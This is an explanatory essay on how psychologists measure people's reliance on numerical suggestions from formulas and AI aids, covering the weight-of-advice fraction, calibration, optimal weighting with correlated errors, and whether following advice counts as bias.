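# Over-reliance on automated advice in numerical estimation: when people adopt a suggested range and when they override it

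## Suggested ranges, and how to measure whether people follow them

A decision aid is a formula, statistical model or AI system that gives a person a suggestion but leaves the final decision to them. Often the suggestion is a number, such as next month's sales of a product, the price an apartment will fetch, or the share of cancerous cells in a tissue sample. People over-rely on an aid when they give its suggestion more influence than they should, given how accurate it is compared with their own judgment, and under-rely on it when they give it too little. Judging whether reliance is excessive first requires a way to measure how far a person followed the aid. Psychologists mostly took their measures from older experiments on advice between people.

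Someone estimating the size of a crowd from a photograph first answers 400 to 600 people. A counting program suggests 590 to 650, and after another look she settles on 520 to 620.

All three answers are ranges, meaning that the estimator gives a lower and an upper bound and claims the true value lies between them. A point estimate would be a single number, and hers might have been 500, the middle of her first range. Stated precision is how narrow a range is, whether or not that narrowness is justified. The program's range is 60 people wide and hers is 200, so the program has the higher stated precision, but the widths alone give no reason to think it counts better than she does.

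Her first range contains the true count if it is 540, and the program's does if it is 640, so a single photograph is weak evidence about how good either estimator is. With many photographs, we can calculate coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, and compare it with the probability the estimator gave. An estimator is well calibrated when the two match, as when 80% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time. Unaided people's ranges usually contain it much less often than they expect. Haran's dissertation on this kind of overconfidence cites earlier work in which people's 90% ranges typically contained the right answer about half the time.

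The ranges people give depend partly on how researchers ask for them. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists three methods. Researchers can ask directly for a lower and an upper limit at some level of confidence. They can ask for points on a probability distribution, such as the two values that the true answer has a 10% and a 90% chance of falling below, which together mark out an 80% range. Or they can divide all possible values into bins and have people judge how likely each bin is to hold the answer. Soll and Klayman found in 2004, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), that people were more overconfident when they produced a single 80% range than when they gave its lower and upper bounds as two separate 90% estimates. To find out whether an aid changed the width of a person's range, researchers therefore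 have to ask for the range in the same way before and after the advice.

### First estimate, suggestion, final estimate

The standard experiment is called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who has to answer, and the "advisor" is whoever or whatever supplies the suggestion. The judge estimates a quantity alone, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Sometimes the researcher pays the judge for accuracy.

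Advice can be presented very simply. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, a 2025 experiment, participants looked at a face and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The next screen showed their rating alongside another number, labeled "the advice", and asked for a revised rating. Participants were not told where the advice came from, which was the average rating of 199 people in an earlier study. Each participant did this for 24 faces and estimated the ages of the same faces in the same way.

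*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a machine adviser. Its 89 participants watched a display of blue and orange pixels and estimated the share of each colour on a slider. A recommended point estimate then appeared on a second slider, and they responded again before seeing the true proportion. On 20% of trials, scattered through the session, no recommendation appeared and participants answered twice. These trials are a useful precaution, since people may change an answer merely because they are asked again. Without such trials, a researcher would credit the whole change to the advice.

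The strength of the procedure is that it records a person's estimate before they see the suggestion. Because the crowd counter's first range is on record, we can tell that she moved towards the program's range. But committing to 400 to 600 also gave her an anchor that she would not have had if she had seen the program's answer when she first looked at the photograph. One proposed explanation for why people make too little use of advice, listed in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they hold too closely to their first estimate and think less about the suggestion. So the procedure may reduce the use of advice that it is meant to measure. Participants also usually know that they will get a second try, which could make them careless with the first. Love and colleagues mention earlier work in which including trials without a recommendation discouraged rushed first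 answers.

### When the suggestion is there from the start

Much real software fills in a suggested number before the person has made an estimate, and she accepts it or types another. Experiments can copy this design, but they then have no initial estimate from her to compare with her final answer.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used both arrangements with the same task in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated what apartments in New York City had sold for, with help from a statistical model that gave point estimates. In the first two experiments, they saw the model's prediction before giving their own price, and the researchers measured deviation, the distance between the two. In the third, participants gave one estimate before seeing the prediction and a final one afterward. The researchers made this change because a small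 deviation doesn't show whether the model influenced a participant. She may have started far from the model's price and moved toward it, or she may have started close and not moved at all, in which case the model had no influence on her price.

It was hard to collect first estimates that the model had not influenced. In a pilot, participants worked through the apartments one at a time, giving a first price, seeing the model's prediction, and then giving a final price. Those who could see the workings of a simple model, with its fixed amounts per bathroom and per square foot, began to give first prices close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula. Their first prices already reflected the model's advice, which would have made their later revisions look small. In the final design, participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that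 there was a model or that they would be able to revise their prices.

Whether people see the advice before or after making their own estimate also changes how they answer. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders in five studies. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates landed close to it than among people who estimated first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, those who estimated first were also more accurate, though both groups did better than people with no advice. By contrast, Yaniv et al. (2012) report that participants who were kept from forming their own opinion weighed other people's opinions more evenly, and were more accurate, than participants who had one. These participants had several opinions to combine, while those in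 the five studies had a single piece of advice, so the results need not contradict each other. Still, a weight on advice measured with one order should not be applied to software that uses the other.

In some experiments, people choose between forecasts, and no distances are measured. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had participants predict outcomes such as those of sporting events, gave them an adviser's best guess, with or without a range around it, and measured how likely they were to choose the adviser's forecast over their own. Many workplaces require a similar choice, and recording it involves no awkward arithmetic. But this method can't detect partial movement, so the crowd counter, who ended up between her own range and the program's, would have to be counted as either having followed the program's range or not.

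### The weight of advice

Where there is a first estimate, most researchers summarise the response with a single fraction, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggestion − first estimate)

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the suggestion that the final estimate covers. Someone who keeps their first estimate scores 0, someone who adopts the suggestion scores 1, and someone who stops halfway scores 0.5. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who says 150, hears 163 and changes to 155. She has moved 5 of a possible 13, a weight of 0.38, so her final answer is an average in which the advice counts for 38% and her first estimate for 62%.

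*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Whether such weights are too low or too high depends on how good the advice was, which the weight itself does not measure.

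Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated weight of advice using the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which removes the direction of the change. Suppose a person's first point estimate is 500, the suggestion is 620, and she then lowers her estimate to 440. The signed formula gives −0.5, but the absolute version gives +0.5, the same score as for someone who moved halfway towards the suggestion. This is a serious problem in studies where people may move away from advice.

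### Midpoint and width

The formula takes single numbers, but the crowd counter gave ranges, so the natural step is to apply the formula twice, once to the middle of the range and once to its width.

| | First range | Suggested range | Final range | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds | 400 to 600 | 590 to 650 | 520 to 620 | |
| Midpoint | 500 | 620 | 570 | 70 / 120 = 0.58 |
| Width | 200 | 60 | 100 | 100 / 140 = 0.71 |

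Her midpoint moved 58% of the way to the program's, and her range narrowed by 71% of the difference in width, so she adopted more of the program's claimed precision than of its estimate of the count. The same calculation shows that her lower bound moved 63% of the way to the program's and her upper bound 40%. These figures are equally correct but harder to interpret, because each bound depends on both where she thinks the count lies and how sure she claims to be.

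This two-part measure extends the standard formula for illustration and is not an established instrument. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) proposes the closest published measure, the "influence of advice", which includes changes in confidence as well as in the best guess. The paper distinguishes between revising a best guess and revising the whole distribution of probabilities that a person assigns to the possible answers.

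Their results give a good reason to want something like this, because when a high-quality adviser largely agreed with a person's opinion, the best guess hardly changed but confidence rose significantly. Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, observed the same with point estimates: advice close to the first estimate often left it unchanged but still made people more confident in it. So a weight of 0 does not show that the advice had no effect. Suppose the counting program had suggested 470 to 530. Its midpoint would be 500, the same as hers, so a researcher who looked only at midpoints would have no movement to measure. If she then narrowed her range to 460 to 540, the weight on width would be 0.86. The program would have made her much more certain, perhaps without good reason.

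The weight on width is undefined when the person's first range and the suggested range are equally wide. It also cannot be calculated when the person starts by editing the aid's range, because there is no first range. In that case, researchers can only compare the final width with the suggested width, and that comparison needs separate treatment because people tend to narrow the ranges they receive.

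### What can go wrong with the fraction

When the first estimate equals the suggestion, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. This is rare in most designs. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which studied patients with schizophrenia and a control group, drew its advice from a pool of real answers that the researchers had fixed beforehand. It excluded the 2.33% of participants' answers that happened to equal the advice. Such exclusions are unavoidable, but they mean that the result describes only cases in which person and aid disagreed, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out about their own averages.

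First estimates that nearly match the suggestion distort the results more than exact matches do, because they stay in the data. Suppose a person first estimates 618, sees a suggestion of 620 and rounds her final answer to 625. She has moved 7 when the suggestion was only 2 away, so her weight is 3.5. If the other nine people in her group each have a weight of 0.3, she raises the group's average from 0.3 to 0.62, although nobody's own weight is close to 0.62.

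Researchers usually respond by cutting off values outside the interval from 0 to 1, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. In the made-up group, the average falls back to 0.37. But the cut-off also piles up answers at exactly the two values that mean "ignored it" and "adopted it". In Love and colleagues' data, 26% of responses lay outside the interval, probably because it is hard to land exactly on a mark with a slider and a mouse. After the cut-off, the histogram of weights had peaks at 0 and 1. These peaks, which were absent from the raw values, looked like evidence that people either stuck to their own answer or adopted the machine's.

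Such peaks are not necessarily artefacts. Love and colleagues concede that when Soll and Larrick reported them in 2009, only 4.6% of responses fell outside the interval, while each peak contained around 10%. In most earlier experiments, people typed their numbers, so they could repeat their own answer or the adviser's exactly. Himmelstein and Budescu also found three clusters, at 0, at 1 and in between, in each of the three datasets they reanalysed.

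Real clusters can also make the average misleading. Suppose ten crowd counters all begin with a point estimate of 500 and see a suggestion of 620. Five change to 620 and five stay at 500. The average weight on the suggestion is 0.5, the same as if all ten had moved to 560, although nobody compromised. The difference matters a lot if the aid may be faulty, because splitting this way puts the aid's whole error into half the answers, while compromising would put half the error into every answer.

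Himmelstein and Budescu model the response to advice in two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Those who compromise then give the advice a weight between 0 and 1. The model estimates the probability of each decision separately from the size of the compromise, because a feature of the situation, such as how far the advice is from the person's own estimate, can affect one and not the other. They applied the model to data from Logg and colleagues, who had reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. They traced this effect to the first stage. People were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, but those who compromised did not give it more weight, which an average weight across all responses would not have shown.

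Love and colleagues prefer not to use the fraction. For each participant, they plot the shift (final minus first estimate) against the distance (suggestion minus first estimate), with one dot per trial, and fit a line. The slope serves as the weight, which avoids dividing by tiny numbers or cutting off any values. Dots along one straight line indicate steady averaging, while dots along two lines, one flat and one at 45 degrees, indicate a person who sometimes ignores the machine and sometimes adopts its answer. Of the 89 participants, 77 were best described by a straight line in at least one of the two phases compared, and 36 in both. The method requires many similar judgements from each person, which a study of apartment prices or medical cases can seldom collect. The slope also has its own bias, because trials on which the suggestion lay far from the first estimate affect the line much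 more than trials on which it lay near.

### The same answers, two different weights

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows how much that can matter. The researchers ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course assignment. Participants played city managers. In each round they read a card about a municipal matter, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, made a forecast, saw a recommendation and submitted a final forecast. The recommendations were point estimates that the researchers had fixed in advance. They labelled each one as coming from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but no live AI system or expert was involved.

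In the first part of the game, each participant played two rounds with each source on its own, for a total of 138 rounds per source. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weight of the advice in two ways. In the first, they dropped rounds with a distance below five units, calculated the usual fraction, cut off values at 0 and 1, and averaged the results within each participant and then across participants. In the second, they used a pooled fit to find the single weight that best predicted all participants' final forecasts.

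| Label on the advice | Average of participants' weights | Pooled fit (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) |

The two methods use the same final forecasts but give different results. The middle column suggests that people discounted the enterprise AI and stayed closer to their own forecasts, while the right-hand column suggests that they gave it nearly two thirds of the weight. The ranking of the sources also changes, with the enterprise AI last by one method and first by the other.

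The pooled figures differ from the plain averages because the pooled fit minimises the squared differences between actual and predicted shifts. Its solution is an average of the individual weights in which each round counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the recommendation. For example, if a participant does not move when the recommendation is 10 units away, but moves 70 units when it is 100 units away, her weights are 0 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.35, but the pooled fit counts the second round a hundred times as much as the first and gives 0.69. The higher pooled figures therefore mean that participants covered a larger part of the distance when their first forecast was far from the recommendation. The weights alone cannot show whether they did so because they sensed that their own forecast was poor.

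The cut-offs, by contrast, made almost no difference in this experiment. Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated the participant averages with minimum distances of one, five and ten units, and with no minimum except that distances of zero were excluded, each time with and without cutting values off at 0 and 1. The average weight people gave the enterprise AI stayed between 0.38 and 0.39, and the weight they gave the human expert stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. The measured weight depended instead on how the researchers averaged, a choice that gets much less attention than outliers do.

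Neither column supports a ranking of the sources. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and none of the paired differences between participant averages was statistically significant. Every participant also met the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so a difference between labels could just as well come from the tasks. The average of participants' weights seems the better guide to the typical response, while the pooled fit is more useful for studying large corrections, which it mostly reflects. Neither measure predicts a single answer well. When the researchers used pooled weights from the first part of the game to predict final forecasts in later rounds, where two recommendations lay on opposite sides of the true value, the predictions missed those forecasts by 30 units on average, more than the 25 units by which the forecasts missed the true value.

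Both methods also assume that the person saw the suggestion. In ten other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to get the personal AI's number. They got it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and in 19.6% with a ten-character code and the shortest limit, and 20 of the 69 never got it. Researchers cannot compute a weight for rounds where the number stayed hidden, even though the aid had no influence on the forecast.

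## What makes reliance excessive

The crowd counter moved the midpoint of her range 58% of the way towards the midpoint of the counting program's range. Whether that was too far depends on the standard, and researchers use two that can lead to opposite conclusions.

Under the more common standard, based on outcomes, a person over-relies when she accepts a wrong suggestion and under-relies when she rejects a right one. The other standard, based on accuracy, compares the influence she gave the suggestion with the influence justified by the program's usual accuracy relative to her own. Suppose the program usually counts crowds much better than she does, but today it suggests 620 for a crowd of 500, and she follows it. She over-relied by the outcome standard but not by the accuracy standard, because she had no sign that the program was wrong this time, and following it keeps her errors small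 over many photographs. If a poor program happens to suggest the right number and she adopts it, she over-relies by the accuracy standard but not by the outcome standard.

For numerical estimates, the outcome standard also needs a cut-off for how large an error makes advice wrong, because almost every suggested number is off by some amount. Whether an error of 20 people in 600 counts as wrong advice depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

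### Counting accepted mistakes

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's answers. Thirteen reported over-reliance, meaning agreement with incorrect advice, and eight reported under-reliance, meaning neglect of correct advice. The reviewers sort the definitions in use into three views. The "traditional" view (ten studies) asks whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The "appropriateness" view (ten studies) considers only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. The "dominance" view (two studies) asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Some cases get three different labels:

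| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

In the top row, the person may have made her mistake before she saw any advice, but the case still counts as over-reliance under the traditional view. In the middle row, she corrects an error with the aid's help, which is appropriate under one view and a form of over-reliance under another. All three views classify a case by whether the person and the aid were right in that instance, regardless of how good the aid is in general.

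Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the outcome standard leads to contradictions. In an invented example, a person and an aid disagree on 100 yes/no cases, of which the aid gets 70 right and the person 30. She can't tell which are which, and she accepts the aid's answer in 70 cases picked more or less at random. She gets 58 right, 49 by accepting good advice and 9 by rejecting bad advice. The outcome standard records 21 cases of over-reliance, where she accepted bad advice, and 21 of under-reliance, where she rejected good advice, so her mistakes look balanced. But if she had accepted everything, she would have got 70 right, and her count of over-reliance would have risen to 30. A researcher who tried to lower that count by making her more sceptical would make her less accurate.

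Guo and colleagues point to the same pattern in published experiments, where people with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the system alone. This suggests that people relied on the system too little, but the researchers traced most of the shortfall to people accepting the system's errors, and called that over-reliance.

The person in the example matched their acceptance rate to the aid's accuracy. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe this as a widely accepted norm, by which an expert should accept about 80% of the suggestions from a system that is right 80% of the time. They object that this isn't enough, because the expert also has to know which suggestions to accept.

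Guo and colleagues handle this by separating two kinds of loss. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who has the same information as the person and must choose between her answer and the aid's. She over-relies if she picks the aid's answer in more of the disagreements than this decision-maker would. In the example, if the cases contain no clue to the aid's mistakes, the rational decision-maker accepts all 100 suggestions, and the person's shortfall of 12 right answers is "reliance loss". If a visible clue marks every one of the 30 bad suggestions, the rational decision-maker accepts only the other 70 and gets everything right. The person's acceptance rate then matches the benchmark, so her shortfall of 42 is all "discrimination loss", which comes from accepting some bad suggestions and rejecting some good ones. Her answers are the same in both versions, but she needs to trust the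 aid more in the first and examine the cases more closely in the second.

### The best weight for two estimates

The crowd counter doesn't have to choose between her number and the program's, so her benchmark is a weight. Let *p* be her error spread, *a* the program's, and *w* the weight she gives its estimate. The error of her final answer is then

final error = (1 − w) × her error + w × program's error

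Assume that neither estimator is biased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero, and that the two sets of errors are independent. The variance of the final error (the square of its spread) is

variance = (1 − w)²p² + w²a²

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, so we differentiate with respect to w and get −2(1 − w)p² + 2wa² = 0. Solving for w gives

w = p² / (p² + a²)

So the weight on the aid's estimate should equal the person's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With error spreads of 100 for her and 60 for the program, this is 10,000 / 13,600, or 0.735, and the combined estimate has an error spread of about 51. Because this is smaller than either spread alone, adopting the program's number outright would be over-reliance by the accuracy standard, even though the program is much more accurate than she is. Her weight of 0.58 was under-reliance because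 it was below 0.735.

Giving the advice slightly too much or too little weight adds little variance, because the added variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. Any weight between 0.47 and 1 produces no more error than using the program alone. At 0.37, the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisers, her error spread would be 67.

If the program counts 80 people too many on average and she doesn't know about this bias, the square of 80 must be added to the program's error variance, and the best weight for its count falls to 0.5. If she does know, she should subtract 80 from the count and give the result a weight of 0.735 again.

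### When the person and the aid share their evidence

Independent errors are a strong assumption for two estimators looking at the same photograph. A dark corner that hides people from her may hide them from the program too. When errors are correlated, the covariance *c* (the correlation times both error spreads) enters the formula:

w = (p² − c) / (p² + a² − 2c)

With a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5 × 100 × 60, or 3,000. The best weight on the program rises to 7,000 / 7,600, or about 0.92. The combined error spread is then about 60, roughly the same as the program's alone, so her estimate adds almost nothing.

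| Weight on the program | Error spread if errors are independent | Error spread if errors correlate at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.37 | 67 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 70 |
| 0.735 | 51 | 62 |
| 0.92 | 56 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. A crowd counter who makes it gives the program's number a weight of 0.735 when she should give it 0.92. Her error spread is 62, slightly worse than if she had adopted the program's number, but she believes it is 51. This false confidence is the larger problem. If her errors follow a bell curve, her 80% ranges will contain the true count only about 71% of the time.

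In this case she double-counts the shared evidence by giving too much weight to *herself*. Correlation neglect causes over-reliance on the aid only when the aid is less accurate than she is. If the numbers were swapped, so that her error spread was 60 and the program's was 100, the program would deserve a weight of 0.08, but neglecting the correlation would lead her to give it 0.26. Her error spread would then rise from 60 without the program to 62 with it.

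A group at MIT and Northwestern University has worked out when this happens. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person estimating a quantity under squared error. The person and the AI system each average a set of clues drawn from a common pool, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the swapped example, she might have 100 clues and the program 36, of which 30 are also hers, so λ is 0.83. If she neglects the overlap, her expected squared error is

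1/T + 2λτ/T²

where τ is the AI's precision (1 divided by its error variance) and T adds to it the precision of her own evidence and of her background expectation. The first term is the error she would have if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. When λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps her. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds 2λ − 1 times her own, counting her background expectation as part of hers. Without such an expectation, the program in the swapped example would need two thirds of her precision, and it has 36%.

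A perfectly rational person can't do worse by seeing more information, so in this model all of the harm comes from how a person combines it. That harm can be much larger than two people in a crowd count. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and an AI system that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two independent flags make it 83% likely. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%.

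The same group (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment called ChatBench in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, then answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85%, while the model alone scored 88%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's own 78.7%.

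MIT's news article on the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), presents as a key finding that AI won't help people who fail to realise its advice repeats what they already know. This finding comes from the mathematical model. In the data, the workers' main failing was giving the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would give it. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and what they already knew, but could not say how much of the overlap workers noticed, because it was small, at about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's.

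The figure of 0.285 also needs careful interpretation. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by having each model answer every question up to 50 times and calculating its accuracy on that question. A worker saw only one answer and couldn't know whether the model got that question right 26 times in 50 or 49. Part of what the researchers call undertrust may therefore be a lack of information, which more trust across the board would not fix.

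### Accepting half the advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, arrive at a bleaker result with simpler arithmetic. Their aids are expert systems and similar programs that recommend a solution to a problem. The aid in their example is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, 60%. Because she knows that the aid is fallible, she considers each suggestion and accepts half of them. When she rejects one, she has to solve the problem in the time she has left, and gets only 40% right. Her overall accuracy is

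0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

A person can carefully use an aid that estimates better than she does and still make worse estimates than she would have made without it.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the time she loses by rejecting a suggestion lowers her accuracy. If she still got 60% right after rejecting one, her total would be 65%, better than working alone but worse than the aid. The second is that she accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often. Anyone who argues that human discretion lets the pair beat the aid has to show that the user is more likely to reject a suggestion when it is wrong.

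Lehner and colleagues expect the objection and reply that the burden of proof lies with the defender. Otherwise we would have to suppose that the less accurate problem-solver can outperform the more accurate one before working on the problem herself. They also answer two other objections. The first is that users might not second-guess a better aid, but they think people are unlikely to hand decisions over to an algorithm they know to be fallible. The second is that the user might learn something useful from the aid's reasoning even when she rejects its conclusion. They reply that she could have the reasoning without the recommendation.

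Their reply on discrimination is a reasonable default but a weak argument, because spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. A person who could never count 600 heads can still see that the program has included the reflections in a shop window. She needs some evidence that the program lacks, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether she has it. The ChatBench results tentatively suggest that people do have some such evidence. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule did 2.6 percentage points better than the real workers with GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse with Llama. The researchers attribute the Llama result to the workers' ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

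A limited ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones doesn't help much, though. If the user accepts 70% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, her score under Lehner and colleagues' equation is 66%, still below the aid's 70%. By the same equation, if she recognises right and wrong suggestions equally well, she must judge 59% of them correctly to beat her own unaided score, and 78% to beat the aid.

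Overlap between what the user and the aid know matters here too, probably more than Lehner and colleagues think. They calculate that a user who can solve only problems the aid also solves would get 67% right with the aid, and they call the effect of this dependence small. But that figure assumes that she gets 60% right when working without the aid's advice, whereas the figure they compare it with assumes 40% after she rejects the advice. With 60% in both cases and the same partial discrimination, the user and aid together get 74% right if their knowledge is independent, which is better than the aid alone, and 67% if it overlaps, which is worse.

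People estimating a number can compromise between their own answer and the program's, which they can't do when choosing between two answers. Suppose the crowd counter, with her error spread of 100 and the program's of 60, adopts the program's number on a random half of the photographs and keeps her own on the rest. Her typical error is 82. If she instead takes the midpoint every time, it is 58, slightly better than the program alone, and she doesn't have to detect any bad suggestions. Both strategies give the program's number an average weight of 0.5. The midpoint loses its advantage over the program alone if shared evidence correlates their errors at 0.5, because its error spread is then 70.

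### Automation bias and base-rate neglect

Automation bias concerns how a person reaches her answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues trace the term to Mosier and colleagues, who studied accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight management systems. The term refers to errors people make when they use an automated suggestion as a shortcut, in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". A person can do this without giving the suggestion much more weight than she should. In the correlated example, a crowd counter who adopts the program's number without looking at the photograph fits the description of automation bias, but she gives the number a weight of 1 where 0.92 would be best, so she loses almost no accuracy. Someone who studies every photograph but overestimates the program's accuracy will over-rely on it without automation bias.

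Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that much over-reliance is base-rate neglect, the failure to consider how common something is before looking at the evidence. In the disease example, a doctor who knows that the system detects 70% of cases might think a flagged patient is 70% likely to be ill, when the correct figure is 6.5%. For quantities, the base rate is what the estimator would expect before seeing the photograph, such as how many people the square usually holds. It should be given its own weight, as a third estimate would be.

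Their paper offers a theory and a prototype interface but no experiment. The theory fits some aids better than others because it treats the aid's output as new evidence to combine with the base rate. A well-calibrated model's output may already reflect the base rate, because the training data did. A doctor who tries to avoid base-rate neglect by lowering such a model's probability for a rare disease counts the rarity twice, which is a form of correlation neglect.

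### Anchoring, and whether following good advice is a bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen, whether or not it is informative. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes the standard demonstration. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked participants what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. Any movement towards the wheel's number was excessive because the number was uninformative and deserved no weight. When the number comes from a competent aid, it deserves some weight, and only movement beyond that weight could be anchoring.

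Collins criticizes two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who explained people's acceptance of wrong AI advice as anchoring bias. In the first, participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, and a statistical model suggested an answer. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. They then reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 test cases, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Participants who had 25 seconds to answer disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those who had less time, though Collins reads the effect as barely significant.

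Collins objects that people aren't biased when they use information they have good reason to believe, even if it leads them astray. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a participant would get 60% right alone, and that her errors are independent of the model's. If the model were 85% accurate, as the researchers told her, it would be right in 79% of the cases where she and the model disagree, so she should follow it. But its real accuracy is 58%, so it will be right in only 48% of those cases. She relied on it slightly too much, but only because the researchers overstated its accuracy.

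The effect of time is harder to dismiss, because having more time doesn't change what a participant knows about the model's accuracy. But it would reveal a bias only if the extra time made people better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just less willing to take it. In the second experiment, the model's real accuracy was about 60%, close to that of people alone. People working without the model did better on the cases it got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of anchoring. Collins notes that people working with the model did better on the cases it got right. Each condition that made participants less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall performance hardly changed.

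Following useful advice is not a bias, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. To show bias, a researcher has to find people who give an aid more weight than its accuracy justifies, as far as they could tell, or who ignore evidence that a particular suggestion is bad. Recent experiments described in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* asked about small visual details in films, using questions that the researchers' AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants working alone answered 27.5% correctly, and those with access to the model 9.2%. The drop is large, but with these questions almost any use of the advice would have lowered accuracy, and the result doesn't show how much weight the model would have deserved on an ordinary set. The rate at which people declined to answer is more informative. In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions,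 while those who could consult it declined only 6%. Access to the model made people more willing to answer questions where they had little knowledge of their own to check its advice against.

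## When people adopt a numerical suggestion and when they override it

People in the film experiments could decline to answer, but participants in most estimation experiments must give a number. They can keep their own, adopt the aid's or settle somewhere between the two. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people do each. Online participants in the United States estimated the prices of 30 apartments on New York's Upper West Side, then went through them again and could change their answers. On the second pass, one group of about 130 people saw a statistical model's price beside each apartment. They left 33% of their estimates unchanged, moved 65% closer to the model's price and moved 2% further away. Of the estimates that moved closer, 47% landed exactly on the model's price, so people adopted the suggestion about 31% of the time and compromised about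 34% of the time.

Some of these changes had nothing to do with the model, since a comparison group that reviewed its prices without advice still changed 29% of them, against 67% in the group with the model. The 33% left unchanged in the model group may also include cases where there was nothing to override. The researchers rounded the model's prices to the nearest $100,000, so a person whose first estimate matched the rounded price would count as having left it unchanged.

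Estimates in the group that saw the model's prices ended up about $105,000 closer to the apartments' listing prices, while the comparison group's improvement was under $8,000 and not statistically significant. People could probably have gained more, on average, by adopting every suggestion. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who collected the apartment data, found that people with a model priced typical apartments more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model itself.

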